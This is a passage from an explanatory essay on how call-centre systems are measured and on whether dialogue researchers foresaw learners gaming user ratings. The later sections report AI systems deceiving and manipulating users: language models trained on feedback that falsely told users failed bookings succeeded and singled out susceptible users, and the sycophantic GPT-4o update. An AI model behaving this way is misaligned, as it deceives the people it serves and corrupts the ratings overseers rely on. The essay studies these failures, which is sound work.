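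A call is automated if the system does what the caller rang for, and partly automated if the system does only some of the work, such as taking an account number before an agent picks up. A problem is resolved if either the system or a person solves it. Microsoft's (2026) guidance on measuring AI agents defines first-contact resolution as fully resolving the customer's issue without a callback, transfer or follow-up, and puts the industry average at around 70 to 75 per cent. A caller whose problem is resolved may still be dissatisfied, for example if getting the right answer took ten irritating minutes.

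Suppose 1,000 people each call a phone company with one problem. The company then redesigns its menu, adding a self-service option and removing the instructions for reaching an agent. All the figures are invented.

| Per 1,000 callers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Call ends in the automated system | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, problem solved | 480 | 500 |
| Of these, caller gives up | 120 | 200 |
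| Caller reaches an agent | 400 | 300 |
| Of these, problem solved | 360 | 270 |
| Of these, problem not solved | 40 | 30 |
| All problems solved | 840 | 770 |

Containment rises from 60 to 70 per cent, but automation rises only from 48 to 50 per cent, and resolution falls from 84 to 77 per cent. Most of the extra contained callers hung up or could not find how to reach an agent.

Repeat calls can reveal a rise in unsolved problems. If half of the people with unsolved problems ring again within a week, the company gets 115 repeat calls instead of 80. But the company could easily misuse this information by no longer counting a call as contained when the same person rings back. Containment would still appear to improve, from 54 to 60 per cent, because half of those who gave up never try again. Some repeat calls are also about new problems, so a change in the number of repeat calls is more informative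 than the number itself.

Hang-ups are also ambiguous, since some callers hang up as soon as they have what they need. To tell these calls from failures, an analyst has to know what the caller wanted and whether the system provided it before the call ended.

A system's containment rate can be much higher than its automation rate. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in the Verizon patent *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, analyse 3,636 real calls to a touch-tone system. The system fully automated 2 per cent of them, and callers abandoned another 18.7 per cent without getting useful information. If those two groups include every call that never reached an agent, the containment rate was about 21 per cent, and nine in ten contained calls were failures.

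### The business case

Automated calls are much cheaper than calls to a live agent. Fluss (2017), in *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs*, puts the cost of a typical agent call at $3.00 to $6.50 in total, and that of an automated call at $0.03 to $0.25 per minute. At the midpoints of these ranges, a five-minute automated call costs about 70 cents, compared with $4.75 for an agent call. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities* that raising containment by 5 to 20 per cent, and the rate at which the system verifies callers' identities by 15 to 25 per cent, can cut a call centre's total costs by 10 to 30 per cent within six months. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it has an interest in the estimate.

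Callers can benefit too. McKinsey points out that when customers of a utility serve themselves, agents are free to deal with gas leaks. Queues can also shrink by more than the number of calls does. In the simplest queueing model, with one agent and randomly timed calls, the average wait is

W = h × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where h is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of the time the agent is busy. With five-minute calls, reducing ρ from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the average wait from 45 minutes to 20. A large centre has many agents and shorter waits, but there too the last few calls removed from a busy line make the most difference.

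An automated system can also answer calls outside working hours, when callers might otherwise get no answer. This helps callers but distorts the containment rate. Every such call counts as contained, whatever happens in it, because there is no agent to reach. A company could therefore raise its containment rate by shortening its agents' hours.

These benefits come from automation and don't depend on hiding the option to speak to an agent. Containment is a reasonable proxy for automation only if callers who need a person can easily reach one.

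### Counting the agent time saved

Peterson and Suhm wanted a measure that a call-centre manager could convert into money. They objected that PARADISE ignores the call centre's costs and gives no guidance for redesigning an interface. Agents cost at least four times as much as everything else in a call centre combined, so they measured the benefit of an IVR system in seconds of agent time.

Their method follows each call from the first prompt until the caller hangs up, including any conversation with an agent, which an IVR log that stops at the transfer leaves out. What callers tell the agent shows why they rang, and so whether the menu sent them to the right place. If many callers ask an agent for something the system already offers, the menu probably describes it badly.

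They then sort the calls into profiles, such as "transferred after hearing information", and calculate

benefit per call = Σ fᵢ Σ A(i, j) Bⱼ

where fᵢ is the share of calls with profile i, A(i, j) is 1 if the system completed task j in that profile and 0 otherwise, and Bⱼ is the agent time that task saves. Taking an account number saves 15 seconds, for example, and reading out information saves 40. A caller who hangs up before the system completes any task adds nothing to the total, whereas the containment rate would count that call as a success.

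The benefit averaged 13.4 seconds per call across the 3,636 calls. About six of those seconds came from capturing account numbers, which the system did in 41.5 per cent of calls. Sending callers to the wrong agents wasted 2.8 seconds per call. These figures are estimates of what an existing system saved, not gains from a redesign, and they rest partly on standard assumptions about each task. Peterson and Suhm explain that measuring the saving directly would mean sending every caller straight to an agent for comparison, which would severely disrupt a working call centre.

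The measure counts the agent's time but not the caller's, so a system that takes three minutes to collect an account number gets the same 15-second credit as one that takes ten seconds.

### When to transfer a caller

A human agent's time is also worth more to callers when the queue is long. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) takes this into account to decide when a system should stop trying and transfer the caller to a person. Companies had relied on ad hoc rules, such as transferring after a fixed number of errors. Paek and Horvitz instead weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a transfer, using one model that predicts from the dialogue whether a call is about to fail and another that represents the call centre's volume and service times.

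A simplified version shows how the two models interact. Suppose that carrying on with the system takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p. An agent always succeeds but takes h minutes after a wait of w minutes. Carrying on saves the caller time on average if

t + (1 − p)(w + h) < w + h, which means p > t / (w + h).

If the system needs two more minutes and the agent needs three, then with a one-minute queue it is worth carrying on only if the chance of success is above 50 per cent (2/4). With a nine-minute queue, a 17 per cent chance is enough (2/12).

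Paek and Horvitz evaluated their procedure by working out how it would have performed on logged calls. This avoids experimenting on callers but can't show how they would have reacted to an earlier transfer. A follow-up, *Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007), studied transfers to human receptionists and showed how the best policy depends on both the system's competence and the receptionists' workload.

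Levin and Pieraccini considered the monetary value of each decision in *Value-Based Optimal Decision for Dialog Systems* (2006). A policy based on these values can differ greatly from one that saves callers' time. At the middle of Fluss's ranges, two more automated minutes cost the company 28 cents and an agent costs $4.75. If the company counts only those costs, it should keep the caller in the system whenever the chance of success is above 6 per cent (0.28 / 4.75). With a one-minute queue, the caller would want a transfer whenever that chance is below 50 per cent. Between 6 and 50 per cent, keeping the caller in the system saves the company money on average but takes more of the caller's time.

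### Testing call flows on live callers

Suendermann and Pieraccini used a method called Contender to test competing designs on real calls. If designers can't agree on a prompt, a time-out or the order of two questions, they build all the versions, and the system picks one at random for each call. A program then compares the results and sends more calls to the versions that are more likely to be best. It keeps sending a few to the others in case the callers or their reasons for calling change.

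The reward was

R = T_A × A − T

where A is the automation rate, T is the average length of a call, and T_A is a trade-off factor that depends on agents' pay and on hosting and telephone charges. This has the same form as the Cambridge reward, but here the weight on success comes from the company's costs.

Measured by those costs, callers' time counts for little. At the middle of Fluss's ranges, an agent call costs as much as 34 automated minutes ($4.75 / $0.14), so T_A is 34 minutes. A design that automates one more call in every hundred is then worth adopting even if it makes each of the hundred calls 20 seconds longer, which adds about 33 minutes in total.

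*Large-scale experiments on data-driven design of commercial spoken dialog systems* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2011) reported on 26 of these tests, covering about 15 million calls. A year later the total was 233 tests and 39 million calls, far more than in any experiment with ELVIS, NJFun or the Cambridge systems. The ten best tests together produced about 100,000 more automated calls a month. Many of the calls came from customers with faulty cable television or internet connections.

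| What the test varied | Calls | Extra automated calls per month, best version against worst |
|---|---|---|
| How the system asks about a television problem | 13,477,810 | 40,362 |
| When it suggests restarting the cable box | 4,322,428 | 28,975 |
| How it predicts television outages | 2,758,963 | 8,198 |

Random assignment makes these comparisons fair, and the samples are large enough to detect small differences. But the gains are upper limits, since a designer working without a test would not always have chosen the worst version. Suendermann and Pieraccini also warn that you can't simply sum the gains from several tests in the same call flow, because an early choice can change which later choice is best.

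How much callers gained depends on the criterion for logging a call as automated. Suendermann and Pieraccini define the automation rate as the share of calls that satisfied the caller's reason for calling, which is stricter than containment. If a company used containment for A instead, the redesign in the example of 1,000 callers would get credit for ten extra percentage points, although only two were genuine. The other eight, which come entirely from callers giving up, would be worth 2.7 minutes per call to the learner.

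Even a careful call log can be wrong. In *How am I Doing?*, Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues (2010) criticised the industry for assuming that statistics from call logs measure performance effectively and that a single number can express it. They describe a caller who said "Cannot send e-mail" and was led by an automated troubleshooter through sending a test message, which supposedly fixed the problem. When asked whether anything else was wrong, the caller said yes and repeated "Cannot send e-mail", and the system restarted the same steps. The caller eventually asked for a person. Had the caller hung up after the first round, the log could have recorded a success.

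### Scoring the caller's experience

Several of the same researchers also developed a measure that did not depend on savings. Evanini and colleagues published it in 2008 as "caller experience", three years before the Ulm group's paper on interaction quality. *System and method for robust evaluation of the user experience*, a patent application by Dayanidhi, Evanini and colleagues (2010), describes it in detail. Experts listen to recordings of whole calls and rate how well the system treated the caller from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), compared with an ideal conversation between two people who had the same information. They are supposed to disregard the caller's mood.

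Fifteen experts each rated about 100 calls to a system that asked callers what they wanted and routed them to one of over 250 destinations. For 202 of these calls, three different experts gave independent ratings. Two experts gave the same rating 54 to 59 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other about 90 per cent of the time. Their average kappa was 0.78, but this version of kappa counts a one-point difference as three quarters of an agreement, so it isn't comparable with the figure for exact scores at Ulm.

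Listening to calls is slow, so Dayanidhi and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,188 other calls to predict the ratings from four facts in the log: how well the system had identified the reason for the call, how many recognition errors occurred, how often the caller asked for an operator, and how the call ended. The first split in the tree was whether the system had misrecognised anything. The tree's average agreement with the experts (0.80) was about the same as their agreement with one another.

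Such a score could reveal the problem with the redesign in the example, because requests for an operator and calls that end without a result should both lower it. It would be less likely to reveal the e-mail caller's problem, at least if the log recorded the first round as a success, but an expert listening to the whole call would have noticed it. The researchers also excluded calls in which the caller never interacted with the system. That is reasonable for judging a conversation, but some of those callers may have been refusing to talk to a machine.

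Developers checked caller experience in these systems but did not optimize for it. Suendermann and Pieraccini mention that programs can predict caller experience, but their reward includes only automation and call length.

### How callers responded

*What's wrong with IVR self‐service* (2008), a survey of adults in three age groups, found that people strongly preferred a human operator. They also thought automated calls took longer and were harder to adapt to their needs. These are perceptions rather than measured times, but they help explain why people tried to get around the systems.

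Some callers pretended to have an old rotary telephone, which can't send touch-tones, so that the system would put them through to a person. Peterson and Suhm treat this as a sign of a confusing menu. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* reports that others pressed zero repeatedly or said "agent" before hearing the options. It also reports that consumer websites publish direct numbers and that one large American mobile operator decided to scrap its IVR system because customers found it so frustrating. The best-known list of ways to reach a person began in 2005, when the programmer Paul English published instructions for many large companies. It grew into the website GetHuman.

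These tricks show that a company can change how callers behave without helping them. A caller who has learned to say "agent" immediately will do so even when the system could have solved the problem in a minute, so a badly designed menu can reduce automation long after the company has improved it. The lists help only callers who look them up, so if a company makes its agents harder to reach, experienced callers may still get through while others give up.

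### Paying by the resolved conversation

Customer-service agents built on language models can take requests that no menu covers, which should increase genuine automation. But callers may miss a larger share of the remaining failures, as users did with the better Cambridge policies.

The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence of resolution because it reflects whether customers came back, though the figure is self-reported. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

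Some sellers of these agents charge for each resolved conversation, an idea older than language models. Dayanidhi and colleagues mention that a company hosting an IVR system may charge its client a fee for every successfully completed call, "as reported in the call log database". The host's own system then keeps the record that determines the host's income. Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, introduced a price of 99 cents per resolution in 2023. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left after the last answer without asking for more help.

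If a caller neither reaches an agent nor calls back, that is weak evidence that the system solved the problem. In the example of the 1,000 callers, suppose a seller charges $1 per resolution and counts every caller who leaves without reaching an agent as resolved. After the redesign, the seller earns $700, although the system solved only 500 problems. If the seller has to exclude customers who return within a week, it still earns $600.

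The client may have little reason to object to paying for these failures. It pays $200 for the 200 callers who gave up, but would have paid $950, at $4.75 each, if all of them had reached an agent. Even if half of them call back and reach an agent, the total is $675. Both companies do better financially when these callers give up than when they reach a person, unless enough of them later take their business elsewhere. A contract that pays only for resolutions confirmed by customers, or by an independent check of a sample of conversations, would remove the seller's incentive but not the client's.

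### Rules on access to a person

Some lawmakers have responded by giving customers a right to human help. Under European Union Directive 2023/2673, people arranging financial services through online tools such as chatbots can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The rule, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, does not cover telephone menus in general.

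Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 goes further by forbidding the companies it covers to rely on answering machines or similar systems alone, and it sets a three-minute waiting standard for most calls. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request.

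A right to speak to a person would also make containment a better measure. If callers know that they can reach an agent quickly at any point, those who stay with the system are more likely to be getting what they need. In the example, many of the 200 people who gave up would speak to an agent instead, and containment would fall towards the true automation rate of 50 per cent. A waiting limit matters because a company without one could offer every caller an agent and still leave them on hold until they hung up. A log that counted only calls answered by agents would record those callers as contained.

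## Did the researchers see that satisfaction could be raised by changing the user?

Researchers who trained dialogue systems on satisfaction could have noticed three problems. Users change as they get used to a system, so a reward fitted to novices may not suit the same people a year later. Any reward is also an imperfect measure of what users want. And when the reward depends on users' ratings, a system can earn a higher reward by making those users easier to please.

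Someone can see that users change and that rewards are faulty without seeing that a learner has an incentive to change the users who rate it. Fixing an outdated or inaccurate reward can even strengthen that incentive. Suppose the invented train line can either check the city before it answers or answer at once. Callers who get the right trains rate the call 4.5 after a check and 5 without one. New callers rate a call with the wrong trains 1, but after months of hearing a greeting that warns of mistakes, they rate it 3.

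| | Callers who get the right trains | Average rating, new callers | Average rating, callers used to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the city first | 95% | 4.33 | 4.43 |
| Answer at once | 80% | 4.20 | 4.60 |

A team that noticed the change in its callers would sensibly refit the reward. But the new reward favours answering at once, which raises the number of callers who get the wrong trains from 5 to 20 in every 100. Using callers' own ratings instead of the formula also favours answering at once.

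Whether that choice is a mistake depends on why the callers changed. If they now look up the time on a website before they leave, a wrong answer does them less harm, and the refitted reward is right. If they have merely stopped expecting anything better, the refitted reward only reflects their lower standards.

### Users who change with experience

At the end of the ELVIS paper, Walker wrote that as callers became more expert, "the performance function might change over time". In this account, callers gain expertise by using the system, so the formula becomes less accurate and a researcher would have to fit it again. Walker does not discuss whether the policy itself might change callers' preferences.

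Singh and colleagues made a similar assumption for NJFun. They expected the learned policy to earn the highest reward from future callers to the extent that their model of the user population was accurate. They built that model from the training calls, so a policy that changed its callers would have made the model less accurate.

By 2014 some researchers were treating changing users as a general problem for reinforcement learning. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, explain that standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, which in dialogue means users who do not change over time. They thought this assumption generally held for simple tasks such as reserving a flight, but might fail in negotiation, where people may change their whole approach to punish an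 arrogant opponent.

### User and system learning together

Pietquin (2012), in *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, observed that people "adapt their behavior to the performances and the strategy" of the system, and called this co-adaptation. The simulators of the time drew each reply from a set of probabilities. Pietquin proposed building co-adaptation into training with a simulated user that pursues a goal as efficiently as it can with the system's help, and so behaves differently when the system does.

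Such a user needs a reward of its own. Pietquin suggested finding one through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. If callers to the train line nearly always repeat a misheard city instead of hanging up, for example, the inferred reward will give much more weight to getting the train information than to saving a turn.

Chandramohan, Geist, Lefèvre and Pietquin developed the idea in *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, published as a book chapter in 2014. According to Georgila and colleagues, they inferred reward functions for both the system and the simulated user from recorded dialogues. The two sides then improved their policies in turn:

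1. Hold the user's policy fixed and find the system policy that earns the system the most reward.
2. Hold the new system policy fixed and find the user policy that earns the user the most reward.
3. Repeat.

On the train line, a simulated user facing a weak recogniser might learn to say only "Leeds". The system might then learn that it rarely needs to confirm a single city name, and the user might learn to give the day just as briefly. Chandramohan and colleagues wanted this kind of mutual adjustment because they thought it largely explained why conversation between people feels natural.

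Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, objected that each side in this scheme still learns as if the other will stay put for a while. They modelled the dialogue as a game instead and trained both players jointly. In a stochastic game, each player i has a reward function

Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂),

where s is the state of the dialogue and a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Their experiments used simulated players with directly opposed interests, and the system learned an effective strategy even when noise garbled what the players said.

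In these models, users can change their behaviour, but their preferences are fixed. The function Rᵢ gives the same reward for the same events however long the players have known each other. In the negotiation that Georgila and colleagues studied, two agents divide apples and oranges. One earns 300 points for an apple and 200 for an orange, and the other earns the reverse. With four of each fruit, an even split gives each agent 1,000 points, and letting each take its favourite gives each 1,200. An agent can discover through its offers that the other prefers oranges, but no offer can change how many points the other earns for an orange.

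Co-adaptation covers the parts of u in S = g(q, u) that affect how people speak and act, such as vocabulary and skill, but not their expectations and standards. A designer could add expectations and standards to the state s, but would then need a model of how the system's behaviour changes them.

Researchers in this area also saw a changing user mainly as a technical obstacle. When both sides learn at once, each must adapt to the other's changing behavior, and learning may never converge. Georgila and colleagues report that English and Heeman had already encountered this problem in 2005. In their own experiments, ordinary Q-learning generally failed to converge, while two methods that change the policy gradually always did. These results don't address whether a system might benefit from changing the user's behavior.

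### Faulty rewards

Researchers openly discussed the weaknesses of their rewards. Paek complained that designers set them by intuition, and Hone and Graham objected to the satisfaction survey. Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, repeated that designers generally wrote the reward by hand. He proposed inferring it from the behaviour of expert humans.

Walker describes a 1996 proposal by Biermann and Long for a tutor that would teach programming to beginners and learn which style of instruction to use. Its reward would depend on how quickly students responded, on the assumption that a delay meant a heavier mental load. But the tutor could also get quick responses by telling students exactly what to type. Students might then come to rely on being told and respond faster still, raising the tutor's reward while they learned less.

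The abstract of Pietquin's talk *Keeping the human in the loop* lists "non-stationarity" and "subjective evaluation" as separate items among the challenges of having a person inside the learning process. If the two are linked, a learner has a reason to change its raters, because the evaluation depends on a person's standards and the learner's actions can shift those standards.

### How close the field came

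Walker's discussion of ELVIS lists seven open issues, including that the learned policy depends on the reward function. None of them is that a learner might raise satisfaction by changing the callers themselves. Pietquin's 2012 paper does not mention this possibility either. Barlier and colleagues argue for a new model because they reject the assumptions that users do not adapt and that user and system always share a goal.

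Some researchers came close to seeing that a system could raise satisfaction by changing the user. Young and colleagues warned that a learner would exploit inconsistencies in a simulated user. The same warning applies to how real callers judge a system when they supply the ratings. Gašić and colleagues observed that callers miss more failures when the system behaves sensibly, so a policy can affect how accurately people judge it.

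Georgila and colleagues imagine a system that changes its strategy when it detects that "a user no longer cares about five star restaurants". Their system would respond to a change in the user's taste, but a system that learned from ratings could also cause one. If a restaurant guide listed only two five-star restaurants, both usually full, it could get higher ratings by talking users out of wanting them.

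Researchers on persuasive dialogue set out to change users. In 2014 Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues trained a system to steer customers' choices by framing, which means describing the options in emotionally charged language. Its reward combined the customer's satisfaction with the system's success in persuading. These researchers clearly knew that a learned policy could change what a person wants. But they made persuasion part of the goal, so their work is not a warning that a system rewarded only for satisfaction might also learn to persuade.

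None of the spoken dialogue papers discussed here contains a clear warning that a system could raise satisfaction by changing the user. Someone may well have described the problem elsewhere, in a thesis, a review or other work on persuasion.

### Possible reasons for the silence

People used ELVIS only in short calls, which left little time for their tastes to develop. This may explain why nobody saw slow changes. But expectations can change much faster. Jokinen and Hurtig influenced people's judgements with a different introduction, and Morabito and colleagues did it with a single page of text. A greeting takes only a few seconds, so the length of the calls doesn't explain why nobody worried about fast changes.

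The small set of actions available to the system is a better explanation. Singh and colleagues wrote that random exploration required them to be "exceptionally careful in designing the actions allowed at each choice-state", so that every random choice would seem sensible to the caller. This also excluded anything like flattery or a misleading promise, and designers who had approved every prompt had little reason to worry about what the system would say.

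Georgila and colleagues report that most approaches assumed a fixed user goal, which was reasonable when researchers assigned the task. But a user's standards can change even when the goal doesn't. For example, someone who needs to get from York to Leeds may judge a wrong answer less harshly after an apologetic greeting. The assumption may have hidden this problem by making it seem that everything important about the user stayed the same.

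Researchers working on POMDPs did not discuss changing the user largely because they relied on simulated users, and the standard simulator had no opinions to influence. That does not explain the same omission in experiments with people. The Cambridge group trained policies on callers' own reports of success, and Ultes and colleagues used paid workers' satisfaction ratings as a reward. In both cases, the rater was a person who had just talked with the system. The Cambridge researchers worried about false reports, but they treated them as errors to filter out.

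The texts most strongly support another explanation, that researchers saw users' adaptation as part of good usability. Walker's case for directive prompts rests on this view. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, a 1999 paper on the TOOT train timetable system, opens with the problem that performance suffers when users "do not respect the limitations" of such systems. The paper's solution gave callers more control by letting them switch TOOT to a different strategy when a call went badly, but the paper still judged the result by overall performance.

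Barlier (2018), in a doctoral thesis, likewise describes a person who adapts to a dialogue system to be as effective as possible. Users often do adapt for their own benefit, and this view fits the evidence on directive prompts in ELVIS. But it also makes it easy to overlook changes that raise the system's score without helping the user.

Researchers in neighbouring fields later questioned this view. Workshop slides published by AFIA (2021), the French association for artificial intelligence, present work on machine learning for sound design in which the user and the program adapt to each other. The slides state the work's assumption that adaptation on both sides is "virtuous", then list negotiation, competition and politics as areas where it may not be.

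Nobody observed a system changing its raters to increase its score, probably because the systems' actions were limited and the users were simulated. Few people looked for this effect, perhaps because researchers viewed adaptation favourably.

### Later statements and tests

Stuart Russell described the incentive to change users in *Human Compatible* (2019), using social media as his example. A program rewarded for clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change their preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict.

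Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave the problem a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the person's reward as r(s, a; θ), where θ stands for the person's present preferences and beliefs, and let θ change in response to the system's actions. Someone then has to decide which version of the person should judge the outcome. Two of the possible objectives are

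current standards: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

original standards: Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀).

A system that learns from ratings as they come in optimises the first sum, which it can raise either by serving the person better or by changing θ. In the train example above, answering at once is better by current standards, but checking the city is better by the original ones.

Judging a system by users' original standards is not safe either, because some changes in those standards are improvements. Suppose that callers once gave top marks to any train that left on time, and then learned from the service to ask whether they would make their connection. A system judged by their earlier standards would not be rewarded for telling them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

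Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models with reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. They used four settings, including personal advice and help with bookings. In the booking setting, the model learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. Models also learned to encourage users' harmful habits if those users rated encouragement highly.

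Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would barely show this. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

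These experiments show that a learner will find and use a weakness in its raters without anyone telling it to. They provide less evidence about how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The false booking also differs from a lasting change in the user's standards. It raises the rating because the user gives it before finding out that the booking is false, like the caller who writes down the wrong train time.

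OpenAI met a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

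OpenAI's usual checks had not stopped the release. Its automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also wrote that it had not fully considered "how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", which is almost the same point Walker had made about email users 25 years earlier.

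OpenAI's account shows that user ratings can reward flattery, but not that flattery changed the users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People discussed their own conflicts with a model that either took their side or did not. Those with the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment does not show that the change in their views caused the higher ratings, since people may simply enjoy agreement. Either way, a model trained on those ratings would move towards sycophantic replies, which change users in this way.

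Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use when they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. This correlation does not show what training on those ratings would do, but it suggests that the incentive Carroll and colleagues described exists outside simulations.

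### What ELVIS lacked

ELVIS also learned from a reward that came partly from users' opinions, but it had far fewer ways to influence them.

| | ELVIS | Models trained by Williams and colleagues | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner could vary | Who led the call, and how to read and summarise messages | Every word of its replies | Every word of its replies |
| Reward | A formula with four measures of the call | Ratings from simulated users | Ratings from real users, alongside other rewards |
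| What it could use to tell users apart | Progress through the call and the type of request | Everything the user had said | Everything the user had said, and sometimes memories of earlier chats |

The most important difference between ELVIS and a language model is in the choice of words. ELVIS could list Kim's messages or start reading the first one, and neither option praised the caller or made a promise. A language model composes each reply, so training can reinforce any phrase that pleases people, including ones no designer considered.

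The subject of the conversation matters too. ELVIS's callers wanted to know when a meeting was, and the system could not have answered by agreeing with them. When people ask a chatbot whether they were right to leave a job or quarrel with a friend, the conversation is about their own opinion, and no timetable or mailbox can show that the answer was wrong.

ELVIS also could not have learned to single out susceptible callers. None of its four state variables described the caller's character, and if 2 per cent of callers were susceptible, only four or five of the 219 training calls would have come from them. A chatbot with millions of users receives enough ratings to learn what works on a small minority, and it can identify them from what they write.

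The reward formula itself offered less protection. ELVIS's reward would not have risen just because callers became more lenient, but it would have risen if more of them reported success. If ELVIS had been free to choose its words, it could have ended each search with "That was everything from Kim". Callers who believed this would have reported success and raised the reward, whether or not it was true.
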